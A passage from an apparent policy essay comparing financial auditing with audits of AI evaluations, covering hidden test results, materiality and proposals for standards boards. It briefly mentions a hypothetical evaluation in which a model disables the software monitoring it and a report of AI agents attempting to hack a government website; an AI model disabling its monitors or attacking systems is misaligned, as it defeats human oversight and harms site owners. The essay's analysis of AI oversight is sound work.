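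Double entry makes an omission harder to maintain, though it would not reveal the mislaid electricity bill. When the company pays the bill in January, its bank balance falls and someone has to record what the payment was for. If the company borrows money secretly, it still has to account for the cash. A developer, however, can delete a test result without changing any other figure. The closest equivalent to a bank balance is its total computing time, which small tests barely affect.

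A company also can't easily hide an ordinary debt for long, because an unpaid supplier sends reminders and may eventually go to court. Unpublished evaluations aren't owed to anyone who would press for them in this way. People harmed in an incident may complain, but they may not know what caused it. When Transluce reported attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, about four months after the first attempt, it still couldn't confidently say whose agents they were.

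Finally, accountants measure omissions in money, so they can add up unrelated ones and compare the total with materiality. Unlisted evaluations have no common unit that would allow this. Of twenty-four unlisted evaluations, twenty-three might be repeats of a harmless test, and one might show the model disabling the software that monitors it.

Financial auditors already judge some misstatements by their nature as well as their size, and auditors of AI evaluations could do the same. They could treat an unlisted result as material if it might have changed the decision to release the model. They could also read every run on the most serious dangers and sample the rest. But they would have no common unit for comparing dangers, so two careful auditors might disagree about which are most serious.

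### Does the financial audit fit at all?

Brown argues that the general assurance standard ISAE 3000 already covers independence, evidence and reporting, and that the field would waste time reinventing them. He thinks the field lacks criteria for technical claims, guidance for systems whose answers vary from one run to the next, and people who understand both AI and assurance.

The computing-log example supports Brown. Choosing the right records, sampling them, projecting the sample's results onto the full set and checking that the records are complete are ordinary audit methods, and they work on evaluation runs once someone has defined what counts as a run. But his plan still needs a recognised body to issue the criteria.

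Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board for AI audit standards. They think fixed standards can do harm because they go out of date quickly. For example, within a year ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and then gained the ability to read and create images. They also distrust industry-run standards and audits, and want regulators, the public and people harmed by AI to take part.

A board for audit standards would fill only part of the gap. In the American system that NTIA describes, one body decides what companies must report and another decides how auditors must check it. Manheim's group wants audits to reveal facts and leave requirements to regulators and lawmakers. With only such a board, an auditor could follow its methods perfectly and still be unable to call a missing risk an omission, because no rule would require the developer to report it. AI evaluation would therefore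 need both the criteria that Brown finds missing and the board that Manheim's group proposes.

A permanent board isn't necessarily fast, either. The American accounting board changed the rule behind Lehman's Repo 105 three years after the bank failed, and required disclosure of supplier finance more than four years after Carillion collapsed. An AI board that took as long would often be writing rules for models developers had already replaced. Publishing detailed tests is also a problem because, as Manheim's group acknowledges, the questions can end up in the data developers use to train the next model, which then passes without being safer. A board might do better to publish what developers must report and keep the test questions secret.

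Fathom describes AI evaluation as a new discipline. Its essay argues that the institutions of older professions, such as standards bodies and rules on independence, carry over well, but that their technical methods largely do not. The argument about methods is right for the risk claim and for much of the testing. For example, Chowdhury's team had to invent a test when a car maker worried that an AI assistant would distract drivers. But the argument is too strong for the evaluation and incident claims, which an auditor can check with familiar methods. Fathom and Brown also disagree less than it seems, since Brown is one of the essay's main interviewees and agrees that technical criteria are missing.

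Brundage and colleagues want to borrow from financial auditing, but they criticize its weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, audits that become box-ticking, and auditors' dependence on their clients for income. Enron, for example, paid Arthur Andersen about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for its audit. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an AI audit should either exclude some kinds of deception and make this clear, or get unusually deep access.

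Auditors' record on fraud looks worse than it is, because nobody can count the frauds that audits prevented. But if auditors struggle to find hidden debts when banks and suppliers hold matching records, it will probably be harder to find test results that an AI developer hides, since no outside party holds matching records. The concern about fees is stronger for AI, because assessors often depend on the developer for access to the model as well as for payment.

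Brundage's group also warns of an "expectations gap", in which the public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud although the auditor promised much less. Readers could easily make a similar mistake with a clean report on a list of evaluations, taking it to mean that the model is safe. To help prevent this, an auditor could write that it found no unlisted evaluations in the logs of three named computing clusters between January and June, and that it did not assess whether the developer had tested for every serious risk.
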